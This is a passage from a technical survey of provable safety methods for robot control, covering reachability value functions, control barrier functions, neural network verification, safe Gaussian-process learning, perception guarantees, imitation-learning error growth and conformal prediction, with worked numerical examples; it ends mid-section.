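Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure in state x, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The *value function* V(x, k) is the smallest margin that will occur from time step k onward if both players make the best possible choices. A computer works it out backward from the final step, where V equals ℓ. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule for each earlier step:

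V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max_u min_d V( f(x, u, d), k + 1 ) )

Here u is the command, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. For each command, the computer finds the most harmful disturbance. It selects the command whose worst outcome is best, then keeps the smaller of that outcome and the present margin. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

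In simple cases, the value function has a formula. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and can brake at 2 m/s², while a tailwind can push it forward at up to 0.5 m/s². The worst wind blows at full strength the whole time and leaves a net braking rate of 1.5 m/s². For a robot at distance p with speed v, and a long enough time horizon,

V(p, v) = p − v²/3

At 3 metres per second and 4 metres from the wall, the value is 1, so the robot can stop at least 1 metre from the wall in any permitted wind. At the same speed but 2.5 metres from the wall, the value is −0.5, and the wind can force a collision whatever the robot does.

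The states with positive V make up the safe set, and the maximising command keeps the robot inside it. A *safety filter* can therefore let any policy control the robot while V is positive and switch to the maximising command just before V reaches zero. In the example, a policy may approach at 3 metres per second until it is 3 metres from the wall, where the filter must brake at full strength because waiting any longer could not guarantee safety. In an experiment that Bansal and colleagues describe, a quadrotor learned by trial and error under such a filter without crashing, although the filter modelled the quadrotor as a point mass.

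The proof requires known dynamics that change smoothly with the state, and fixed limits on the commands and the disturbance. The filter also requires the current state and a definition of which states count as failures. A calculation over ten seconds guarantees safety for only ten seconds, unless V has stopped changing from step to step, in which case the same safe set holds for all time.

### What a grid costs

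For most robots, V has no formula, so the usual method stores its value at every point of a grid that covers the possible states. The table shows the size of the grid with 50 points per dimension and four bytes per value.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 megabytes |
| 6 | 16 billion | 63 gigabytes |
| 10 | 98 million billion | 390,000 terabytes |

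Two aircraft at constant speed and altitude need only three dimensions, two for their relative position and one for their relative heading. A quadrotor needs 12 or 13 for its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation.

Faster hardware can now solve reachability problems on small grids while the robot moves. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved the two-aircraft problem 112 times a second on a workstation graphics card, using 51 points per dimension. A four-dimensional pursuit problem ran 61 times a second with 31 points per dimension, but each solution took 0.22 seconds with 51. At the same speed per point, a six-dimensional problem with 51 points per dimension would take almost ten minutes and need more memory than the card has. Weekly and Bayen state that their speedup changes only the constant factors, so computation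 still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The speed still matters because most earlier filters used a value function that took minutes or hours to calculate before the mission. If the wind exceeds the assumed limit during the mission, the stored safe set is wrong. A robot that recalculates V in flight can use a new limit at once, although something else has to measure the wind and supply that limit.

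A grid also introduces errors of its own. V is known only at the grid points, and the computer estimates the slopes between them.

 

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that grid methods generally do not account for these errors, so a computed safe set may include unsafe states. For example, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set for the four-dimensional problem was about 7% smaller than that of a widely used reference program. Almost all of the difference came from how the two programs treat the edges of the grid and how strongly they smooth the solution.

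### Which approximations keep the proof?

The 2025 method calculates upper and lower bounds on V that include the grid error, and its examples have up to five dimensions. To handle more dimensions while keeping the proof, engineers usually exploit the structure of the dynamics. If a six-dimensional system splits into two three-dimensional parts, two grids totaling 250,000 points replace one with 16 billion. Bansal and colleagues report such exact decompositions for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. When the parts influence each other too much for an exact split, engineers can treat some of one part's states as disturbances to the other. The calculated safe set is then smaller than necessary, which is inefficient but still safe.

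For linear dynamics, the Hopf formula reduces computing V at any single state to an optimization problem that needs no grid. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the formula to nonlinear systems, often without rigorous guarantees. Some recent methods restore the guarantee by bounding the linear model's error and treating it as another disturbance.

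Neural networks can handle many more dimensions. In DeepReach (2021), a network learns V by reducing its violation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at millions of random states. Training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but an overestimate can label a dangerous state safe, while an underestimate only makes the robot cautious. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) therefore use a modified equation to train the network to underestimate V slightly. They prove that the exact solution of this equation is never above the true V and never more than ετ below it, where ε is a chosen margin and τ is the time remaining.

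The proof concerns that exact solution, which the trained network only approximates. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor, the network still violated the required inequality at 3% of sampled states, compared with 49% for DeepReach. The quadrotor hit an obstacle in 8.5% of trials without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable from the starting state. In a six-dimensional version of the two-aircraft problem, every trial started from a state that a grid solution had classed as safe, but ConDR's filter still allowed collisions in 2.1% of trials against a simple pursuer and 7.8% against a stronger one.

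The margin ε also gives some protection against an inaccurate model. If the network satisfied the stricter inequality everywhere, its safe set would remain valid for any model error that changes the equation by no more than ε. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, collision rates stayed steady until the relative change in speed reached about ε.

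Feng and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 80 dimensions. They checked some of the results with a statistical test from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). In a ten-dimensional problem with two cars at a narrow passage, the network classed 4.99% of all states as safe. The test confirmed a region covering 3.76% of all states, in which no more than 1% of states lead to failure. It could not confirm any region for the two older methods in the comparison. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) instead adjusts a learned filter's threshold during operation, which gives what the paper calls a "soft" guarantee on the filter's long-run error rate.

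A worst-case proof for a trained network must cover every state, not just a sample. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use a solver to search the whole range of states and times for a point where the network's error exceeds a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, they train the network further near that point and search again. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the true V must lie within a known distance of the network's value. Their worked example is a cart whose state consists of its position and velocity.

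| Approach | Dimensions in the examples | Worst-case proof for the computed safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | 2 to 4 | Only if the grid error is negligible |
| Grid with error bounds | Up to 5 | Yes |
| Decomposition | 6 and 10 | Yes, apart from grid error |
| Network with a solver check | 2 | Yes |
| ConDR | 3 to 13 | No, only for the exact solution it approximates |
| Feng and colleagues' networks | Up to 80 | No |

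### Control barrier functions

Reachability analysis looks for the largest possible safe set. A *control barrier function* starts from a safe set that the engineers choose, which makes the calculation far smaller. They describe the set by a function h(q) of the robot's state q that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity v, the condition is that every state must have a command with

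∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q)

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and the *gain* α is a positive number the engineers choose. h may fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as the robot gets closer. If the robot always obeys the inequality, h after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

The filter takes the policy's command and finds the nearest command that satisfies the condition:

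minimise ‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q)

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With a single constraint, it has an explicit solution. The filter leaves a safe command unchanged and otherwise adds the smallest correction needed, in the direction that increases h fastest.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the centre of a round column with a radius of 1 metre. Let d be the distance to the centre, r the radius and h = d² − r². At this point h is 3, and each metre per second of approach speed lowers it at a rate of 4. The highest permitted approach speed is

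α(d² − r²)/2d

With a gain of 1, the limit on speed towards the column is 0.75 metres per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the column and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the first to 0.75 and leaves the second unchanged. At 1.5 metres from the column's centre, the limit is 0.42 metres per second, and at the surface it is zero.

The choice of h affects the limit even when the safe set is the same. With h = d − r, the robot could approach at 1 metre per second from the same position. Neither choice guarantees that the robot will get past the column. If the policy keeps steering straight at the centre, the filter slows the robot almost to a stop in front of the column, and the robot stays there.

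### When the filter's information is wrong

If the column's true radius is 1.5 metres, the limit at 2 metres from the centre should be about 0.44 metres per second, but the filter still allows 0.75. A robot that drives at the filter's limit hits the column in less than a second, at 0.42 metres per second. This happens even though the filter satisfies its inequality throughout, because the inequality assumes a smaller column than the real one.

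The robust remedy replaces each uncertain quantity with its worst value in a stated range. The next table applies this to the same robot with a measured distance of 2 metres.

| What the filter allows for | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 m/s |
| Measurement up to 0.1 seconds old, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Error of up to 0.2 m in the distance | 0.62 m/s |
| Drift of up to 0.2 m/s towards the column | 0.55 m/s |
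| Radius of up to 1.5 m | 0.44 m/s |
| All four together | 0.006 m/s |

Each allowance alone is tolerable, but together they bring the robot almost to a standstill at a measured distance of one metre from the column. Some robust filters avoid this by estimating the actual disturbance during operation instead of always assuming the worst case. Yang, Werner and colleagues (*CBF-RL*, 2025) observe that such methods improve reliability but add considerable complexity and computation.

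Limits on the commands need a different remedy. The definition of a barrier function that Yang and colleagues use allows commands of any size, but a real robot has limited braking. With a gain of 5, the filter in the example would permit 3.75 m/s at 1 metre from the column's surface. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 3.5 metres to stop from that speed. Engineers can choose a lower gain, or they can include the speed in the state and subtract the braking distance from h, which gives a function much like V in the wall example. A reachability value function already accounts for the limits on braking and wind, but calculating V again takes a lot of computation. The filter for hidden obstacles in *OcclusionCBF* avoids that computation by simulating one emergency manoeuvre from the current state.

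Feng and colleagues treated delay as a disturbance. Their small radio-controlled car received commands from a laptop with a total delay of about 50 milliseconds, during which the car travels 7.5 centimetres at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. They trained the value function against sideways drift and weakened controls, then made these disturbances strong enough to cover the delay and other modelling errors. With the filter, the car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, whereas it collided three times in the first lap without the filter. The chosen disturbances were sufficient on that track, but Feng and colleagues did not prove that they include every effect of a 50-millisecond delay.

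Hsu and colleagues point out that both kinds of filter also need a value function or barrier function before the robot starts to learn, and that such a function is hard to obtain for a robot with many state variables.

### A humanoid trained with a filter and tested without one

Filters are difficult to use on humanoid robots, which have many joints, noisy state estimates and little spare computing power. Yang and colleagues therefore use the barrier function only during training. In simulation, the filter corrects the policy's unsafe commands, and the policy loses reward for each correction. The policy gradually learns to give commands that need no correction, and it runs on the real robot without the filter.

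Their theorem covers a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, with the filter switched on and a new command every Δt seconds. After k commands,

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt)

The first term on the right is the step-by-step version of the exponential limit. The second allows for the error from holding each command constant until the next one. As Δt approaches zero, μ shrinks faster than Δt, so this error disappears. But for any actual step length, the theorem allows h to fall slightly below zero. The theorem also requires h to be smooth. In the navigation test, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever the two nearest are equally close, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

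That test used a simulated point robot in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share in which it reached its goal.

| Safety measures in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| None | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward did worse on its own than a policy with no safety training, apparently because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections. When tested without a filter, policies trained with both the filter and the reward beat those trained with the reward alone by only eight environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The advantage was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented collisions during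 training and made learning faster.

The hardware tests used the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. For obstacle avoidance, Yang and colleagues modelled the robot as a point with a commanded velocity. For stairs, they used the position of the swinging foot, with h as the foot's distance from the next riser. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when instructed to walk into them. It climbed stairs by feel alone, including 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled.

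The theorem covers none of these runs because the filter was off, a walking robot does not reach a commanded velocity instantly, and the camera software approximated the obstacles as cylinders. Switching on an ordinary filter would not have made the proof apply, because the errors in the robot's model and state estimate would remain. A robust filter could allow for those errors if engineers knew how large they could be, but it might slow the robot as much as in the column example.

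Without a filter, trials are the only evidence of how often the policy fails. The simulated point robot succeeded in 927 of 1,000 environments, which implies, with 99% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 90%. Yang and colleagues give no success rate for the humanoid.

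## What can be guaranteed if the dynamics or the controller are learned?

A safety filter protects any policy, but it needs accurate equations for the robot's motion. Many robots run a neural network without a filter, and some have no equations accurate enough for building a filter. Researchers can still prove guarantees for these robots, but they have to replace the learned dynamics or controller in the proof with an assumption about it.

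| What the robot learns | What engineers must know instead | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Its dynamics | How strongly the unknown part of the dynamics can vary, and a policy that already works near the goal | With high probability, the robot stays in a certified region and returns to its goal |
| Its controller | The dynamics and limits on the disturbances | Every trajectory from a set of starting states |
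| How to find its position from camera images | The dynamics, and how quickly the position error grows away from the training images | The robot stays close to states it visited in training |
| Behaviour copied from an expert | That the robot is stable under the copied policy, or that the demonstrations cover enough states | The robot's total cost is close to the expert's |

### Learning the dynamics inside a safe region

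In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start from a rough model of the robot and let the robot learn the model's errors by experiment. The robot must never leave its *region of attraction*, a set of states from which the policy always brings the robot back to its goal while keeping it inside the set.

To find such a region, they use a *Lyapunov function* v, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A pendulum with friction, for example, loses energy until it hangs still. If v falls at every step from every state where v is at most c, then a robot that starts in one of these states never reaches a state where v is above c, and it eventually arrives at the goal.

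If the equations for the wheeled robot in the corridor are exact, its controller halves v, the robot's distance from the line, at every step, and the whole corridor is safe. If the robot has to learn its dynamics, it can only estimate its next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues get this estimate from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every state and command. σ is small near past measurements and grows farther from them. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction for all states and commands at once.

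At 0.4 metres from the line, the predicted distance after the next step is 0.2 metres. If βσ is 0.1 there, the distance will be at most 0.3 metres, so v certainly falls. At 1 metre, the predicted distance is 0.5 metres, but the robot has few measurements there and βσ might be 0.6. The next distance could then be 1.1 metres, so the robot cannot count this state as safe.

A computer can't check every state, so it checks a grid and requires a larger fall at each grid point:

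v_next < v(x) − Lτ

Here v_next is the highest value that v could have after the next step, and τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. L limits how much the change in v can differ between neighbouring states, and it depends on *Lipschitz constants*, which are limits on the steepness of v, the dynamics and the policy. If these constants are 1, 1.2 and 0.5 for the corridor robot, L is 2.8, and with a τ of 1 centimetre, v must fall by at least 2.8 centimetres. The state at 0.4 metres passes this check easily, but states within about 6 centimetres of the line fail it even with a perfect model, because halving the distance doesn't lower v enough. The method must therefore assume an initial policy that already works in a small region around the goal.

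The certified region grows as the robot collects data. The robot tries the state-command pair with the most uncertain outcome among those that certainly keep it inside the region, and the new measurement reduces σ nearby. The computer then improves the policy and looks for the largest c for which the whole grid passes. If new measurements reduce βσ at 1 metre from 0.6 to 0.3, the next distance is at most 0.8 metres and that state passes too. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this procedure eventually explores everything that can be safely explored with the given Lyapunov function, up to a chosen accuracy. Their practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration.

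They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The learned policy, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, balanced the pendulum much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

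Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the fixed policy with a planner in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The planner calculates confidence intervals for a whole trajectory and accepts only plans that end in a known safe set, much like the planners that always keep a way to escape. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

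### Can engineers know the norm bound?

The guarantee depends on β being large enough. For n measurements with noise level s, Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β = B + 4s √( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) )

where γ measures how much n measurements could reveal about the dynamics. B is an upper limit on the *RKHS norm* of the model's error. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that the Gaussian process can represent.) The norm is a single number that is larger for functions that are larger or vary more rapidly.

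In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical intervals were too wide for efficient learning. The formula never gives less than B, so β = 2 can satisfy it only if B is below 2. They acknowledge that this choice gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this experiment, although the experiment shows that the method can work.

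In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined a related family of algorithms that tune a controller's settings on a real machine while avoiding unsafe ones. As far as they knew, every earlier implementation had taken the same shortcut of replacing the theoretical β with a constant, usually 2. In their simulations, the true function sometimes left the resulting intervals even under fairly benign conditions. They recommend a tighter formula that is nearly as convenient, but it still requires B, and they know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

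If B is too small, the algorithm can try unsafe settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that choosing a very large B to avoid this can make the intervals so wide that the algorithm finds no new setting it is allowed to try.

Data alone generally cannot give an upper limit on the norm either, only a lower one, since the function could have a narrow spike between two measurements (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). Their paper, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, presents a method that calculates this lower limit for denser and denser samples, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates. The method does not cover the popular Gaussian kernel. It also needs noise-free samples of a sufficiently smooth function, so it is better suited to functions that a computer can evaluate exactly than to measurements from a real robot. *Safe exploration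 in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that estimates the norm during operation, but Wenzel and colleagues wrote a year later that they knew of no earlier reliable method with a solid theoretical foundation. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also describes the problem as largely unsolved.

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. Suppose a controller setting scores 0.8 in a test, the measurement is off by at most 0.05, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit change in the setting (the Lipschitz constant). The true score is then at least 0.75. If every score of at least 0.5 is safe, the robot may try any setting within 0.125 of the tested one, because the score cannot fall below 0.5 within that distance. The Gaussian process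 only suggests which of the safe settings to try next, so a poor choice of β makes learning slower but not dangerous. Engineers can sometimes work out a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulator, but if they set it too low, this guarantee fails too.

### Pushing sets of states through a neural network

If engineers know the dynamics and only the controller is a neural network, they can aim for a worst-case guarantee. A program called a verifier calculates sets that contain every state the robot could reach, as Althoff and colleagues did for their helicopter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such program, describes how to calculate each set from the previous one, so that together they form a tube around all possible trajectories.

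The sets are larger than the exact ones because calculating a network's exact outputs for a whole set of inputs is intractable in general. Many networks consist of neurons called ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). If the input x to one neuron lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can replace this function with a straight line and an error term, 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, which covers every possible output. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the error term shrinks to ±0.025, and if x is always positive, the output is exactly x and there is no error term. Small input sets therefore allow much more accurate calculations.

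If a verifier overestimates the range of possible states at one step, the excess carries into the next. Suppose a robot's position x lies between −1 and 1, and its controller gives the command −0.5x. The next position is x − 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that calculates the command's range separately gets −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5. The result is too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that a positive position always comes with a negative command. After ten steps, the calculated range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true range extends to about 0.001.

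The shape of the sets also matters. If the dynamics rotate the state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of states keeps its size, but an upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new box at every step, the box is 32 times too wide after ten steps. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists this *wrapping effect* as a reason early combinations of network verifiers and reachability programs became inaccurate so quickly.

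Verifiers have two main ways to limit the growth. The first is to track how quantities depend on each other across several steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which goes one step at a time and takes less computation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes versions of both that use an optimizer to search for the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable. The second way is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and check each one separately. Halving the range of every variable creates 64 pieces for a robot with six state variables and 4,096 for one with twelve, so good verifiers split only where necessary.

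The systems in these tests are still small. One problem in *Closing the Loop*, taken from a 2025 competition for verifiers, has six state variables and involves controlling the orientation of a rotating body for 30 steps. Successful verification runs took 2.4 to 20 seconds, but one tool's result was inconclusive.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the growth of the sets during training. At each step, they surround the measured state with a set of states that the sensors could have confused with it, and push this set through the controller. The sets are *zonotopes*, which consist of a centre c and a list of directions gᵢ:

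{ c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … , with every βᵢ between −1 and 1 }

Rotating a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, so rotation causes no wrapping. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a new direction to the zonotope for its error term. Training rewards good performance at the centre and penalizes the width of the set of resulting commands, so the controller learns to respond similarly to states that its sensors could confuse.

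Wendl and colleagues trained small networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, on four simulated tasks: navigating around an obstacle, balancing an inverted pendulum, and flying quadrotors in one and two dimensions. For each policy, they calculated a lower bound on the reward that holds for every trajectory in the tube. Set-based training produced controllers that could be verified with state measurement errors up to nine times larger than with standard training. Three methods that train against simulated attacks made controllers more robust to those attacks but didn't improve the verified result over standard training.

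Verification also became faster. The table gives the time in seconds that four verifiers needed for the navigation task.

| Verifier | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 4.5 |
| NNV | No proof | 1,903 |

The set-based controllers are more cautious than ordinary ones and can do worse when measurement errors are small or absent. One quadrotor, for example, took longer to reach its target height. The proofs also require exact equations and limits on the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues could only test their controller for a simulated one-legged hopping robot against simulated attacks, because existing verifiers do not support the complex dynamics of such robots.

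### Checking a neural Lyapunov function

A tube covers only as many steps as the verifier calculates. A Lyapunov function can extend the guarantee to unlimited time, and a neural network can serve as one if nobody can write down a suitable formula. The network's output must be positive everywhere except at the goal, and it must fall along the robot's motion from every state in the region, not just the sampled ones.

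*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal, a solver that searches a whole region for violations, to prove that a controller can hold an iron ball at a chosen height with a magnet. The system has three state variables. A small region around the goal again needs separate treatment. The paper linearizes the system there and shows that all the eigenvalues have negative real parts (the largest is about −7.5), so small deviations die out. The certified region must also be a level set, meaning all states where the Lyapunov function is below some c. Otherwise, the system could move from a state where the function falls to one where it rises.

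*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) divides the region into boxes, calculates a bound on the network's behaviour in each box and splits the boxes where the bound is inconclusive. It also bounds the network's second and third derivatives, which makes verification much faster. The method allows for disturbances and worked on six simulated systems. The computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and the paper describes verifying very large systems as an open problem.

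A certificate can also be useful without a proof about new situations. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) train a Lyapunov-like function on successful trajectories from a few related tasks, then count how often a policy violates its conditions in new tasks. Policies with fewer violations tended to solve more of the tasks. However, their theorem guarantees success only for the trajectories used to define the certificate, and a simple check could confirm that those reached their goals. For new tasks, the violation count can help compare policies and find their mistakes, but it does not bound the failure rate.

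### Cameras are reliable near their training data

The verifiers above need a mathematical description of everything between the robot's state and its command. If the robot uses a camera, this includes a formula for how every pixel depends on the robot's position, which engineers rarely have. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, avoid this problem by treating the camera and the software that interprets its images as a single sensor with limited error. They assume known linear dynamics and a learned *perception map* that estimates the robot's position from an image.

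The perception map is accurate near the states where it was trained, so the robot needs to stay close to them. But the robot can stay close only if its position estimates are accurate. Dean and colleagues break this circle with two inequalities:

error ≤ R₀ + S · distance

distance ≤ D + Φ · error

"Distance" means how far the robot is from its training data. R₀ is the largest error on the training data, S limits how quickly the error grows away from them, and D is how far the robot would stray from them if its position estimates were perfect. Φ measures how strongly the controller reacts to perception errors. If SΦ is less than 1, combining the two inequalities gives

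error ≤ (R₀ + SD) / (1 − SΦ)

distance ≤ (D + ΦR₀) / (1 − SΦ)

The paper's theorem omits the factor S in front of D, but its proof leads to the formula above. The assumption about S needs to hold only within a radius r of the training data, so the distance must also stay below r.

Suppose R₀ is 0.05 metres, D is 0.1 metres, Φ is 2 and r is 1 metre. If the error grows by at most 0.2 metres per metre, the robot stays within 0.33 metres of its training data and the position error stays within 0.12 metres. If the error can grow by 0.45 metres per metre, the formula gives a distance of 2 metres, which is more than r, so the guarantee fails.

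Engineers can restore the guarantee by using a controller that reacts less to the camera, but the robot then follows its planned path less closely. Dean and colleagues also prove that their limit on Φ is not overcautious for some systems. If Φ reaches 1/S in those systems, a perception error that grows no faster than S allows can still make the robot unstable.

Estimating S requires measuring the error at many points around each training state. The number of points depends on the number of state variables, not on the number of pixels. With four state variables, a radius of 1 metre and a spacing of 0.1, each training state needs about 10,000 points. The largest slope in the sample can still be lower than S, so the estimate includes an added margin, which depends on another smoothness constant that can't be determined from the data.

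Dean and colleagues used dashboard images to steer a simple vehicle model around a fixed track in a driving simulator. One perception map was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and another compared each image with a database of about 200 images from known positions. Standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, whereas the robust controllers stayed close to it. The image-matching map may not meet the smoothness condition when a match fails, but they saw no such failure with the robust controller.

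This guarantee applies to a known scene, in which the robot's state determines the image except for noise. The noise's effect on the position estimate must stay within a known limit. A newly parked truck or snow could change the error at every point on the track. The drone's generalization bound covers new obstacle fields but allows some failures.

### Why small errors grow in imitation learning

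A policy that copies an expert usually makes a small error at every step. Whether these errors matter depends on what happens to them over later steps. The table shows how far a robot ends up from the expert's path if it makes a new 1-centimetre error at each of 100 steps.

| What each step does to the existing error | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Halves it | 2 cm |
| Reduces it by 10% | 10 cm |
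| Leaves it unchanged | 1 m |
| Increases it by 5% | 26 m |

A stable robot might seem to be safe from the last case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it isn't. They use a strong definition of stability. If two copies of the robot start in different states x₁ and x₁′ and receive different commands u and u′, the distance between them must satisfy

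‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖

with ρ below 1, so that the effect of every past difference dies out exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the robot meets this condition both on its own and under the expert's control. A smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations can still make errors that grow as 1.05ᴴ over H steps, until they reach a limit set by the policy's smoothness. Over 100 steps this is a factor of about 130, and over 200 steps about 17,000.

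The construction uses two robots with different dynamics, each with its own expert. In the relevant demonstrations, both experts move along the same line and give the same commands, so the data are not enough to identify which robot the learner controls. A small error elsewhere in the task pushes the robot sideways off the line, and the learner has no demonstration of how to respond. Simchowitz and colleagues chose the dynamics so that any smooth response that matches the demonstrations makes the sideways error grow on at least one of the two robots. Even ignoring the error can be dangerous, because each robot is stable when it receives no commands, but copying the expert along the line can remove the effect that kept it stable.

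This worst-case result proves that such tasks exist, not that ordinary robots behave this way. Earlier theoretical results were more favorable because they depended on the assumption that a learner could often copy the expert's action exactly. This is realistic for a chess move, but a learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly.

One condition that prevents the growth is stability under the learned policy. If the robot meets the definition above while it follows that policy, and the policy's Lipschitz constant is K, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

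(2 + K) · C / (1 − ρ)

times the total imitation error on the expert's own trajectories. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, this factor is 30, however long the task lasts. But engineers need to know something about the dynamics to establish that the learned policy has this property. If they know the dynamics fully, they can restrict training to policies that keep the robot stable, although the search may take a lot of computation.

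Ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth policy also avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the robot stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In some systems, adding random noise to the expert's commands provides this spread, and the demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small deviations.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several policies on a simulated version of their difficult task. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the robot's performance got worse. Measuring only the held-out error would miss this problem, but a test or generalization bound based on whole rollouts would account for it. Over long runs, even random commands did better than the learned policies, because the robot's stability kept the effects of random commands from building up.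 Diffusion policies, which generate commands from random noise, did better than ordinary cloning. They improved further with *action chunking*, where the policy chooses four or eight commands at once and carries them out before observing the state again.

Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to the robot's stability between decisions, which a balancing robot lacks. For robots that are unstable without control, they prove that no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth, however complex its policy. In their construction, errors double at each step until they reach a fixed limit, so they can grow by a factor of about a million in 20 steps. The proof for 20 steps needs a system with at least 30 state variables, and in a system with a single state variable some unusual policies can avoid the problem.

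## What do conformal prediction and scenario optimization guarantee, and when do they fail?

Guarantees for learned robots often depend on constants that data cannot confirm, such as a norm bound or a limit on how steeply a perception error grows. *Conformal prediction* avoids these constants by using a model's past errors to set a margin for its next error. *Scenario optimization* uses sampled cases to choose a complete design. Both methods require new cases to resemble the old ones. This condition can fail when a robot acts on its own margin, because its actions can change the cases it encounters.

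### The ranking argument

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its engineers have recorded 99 walks. For each walk, they note the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They use the 95th smallest of these 99 errors, say 0.7 metres, as the margin.

If the next walk and the 99 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, with

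k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

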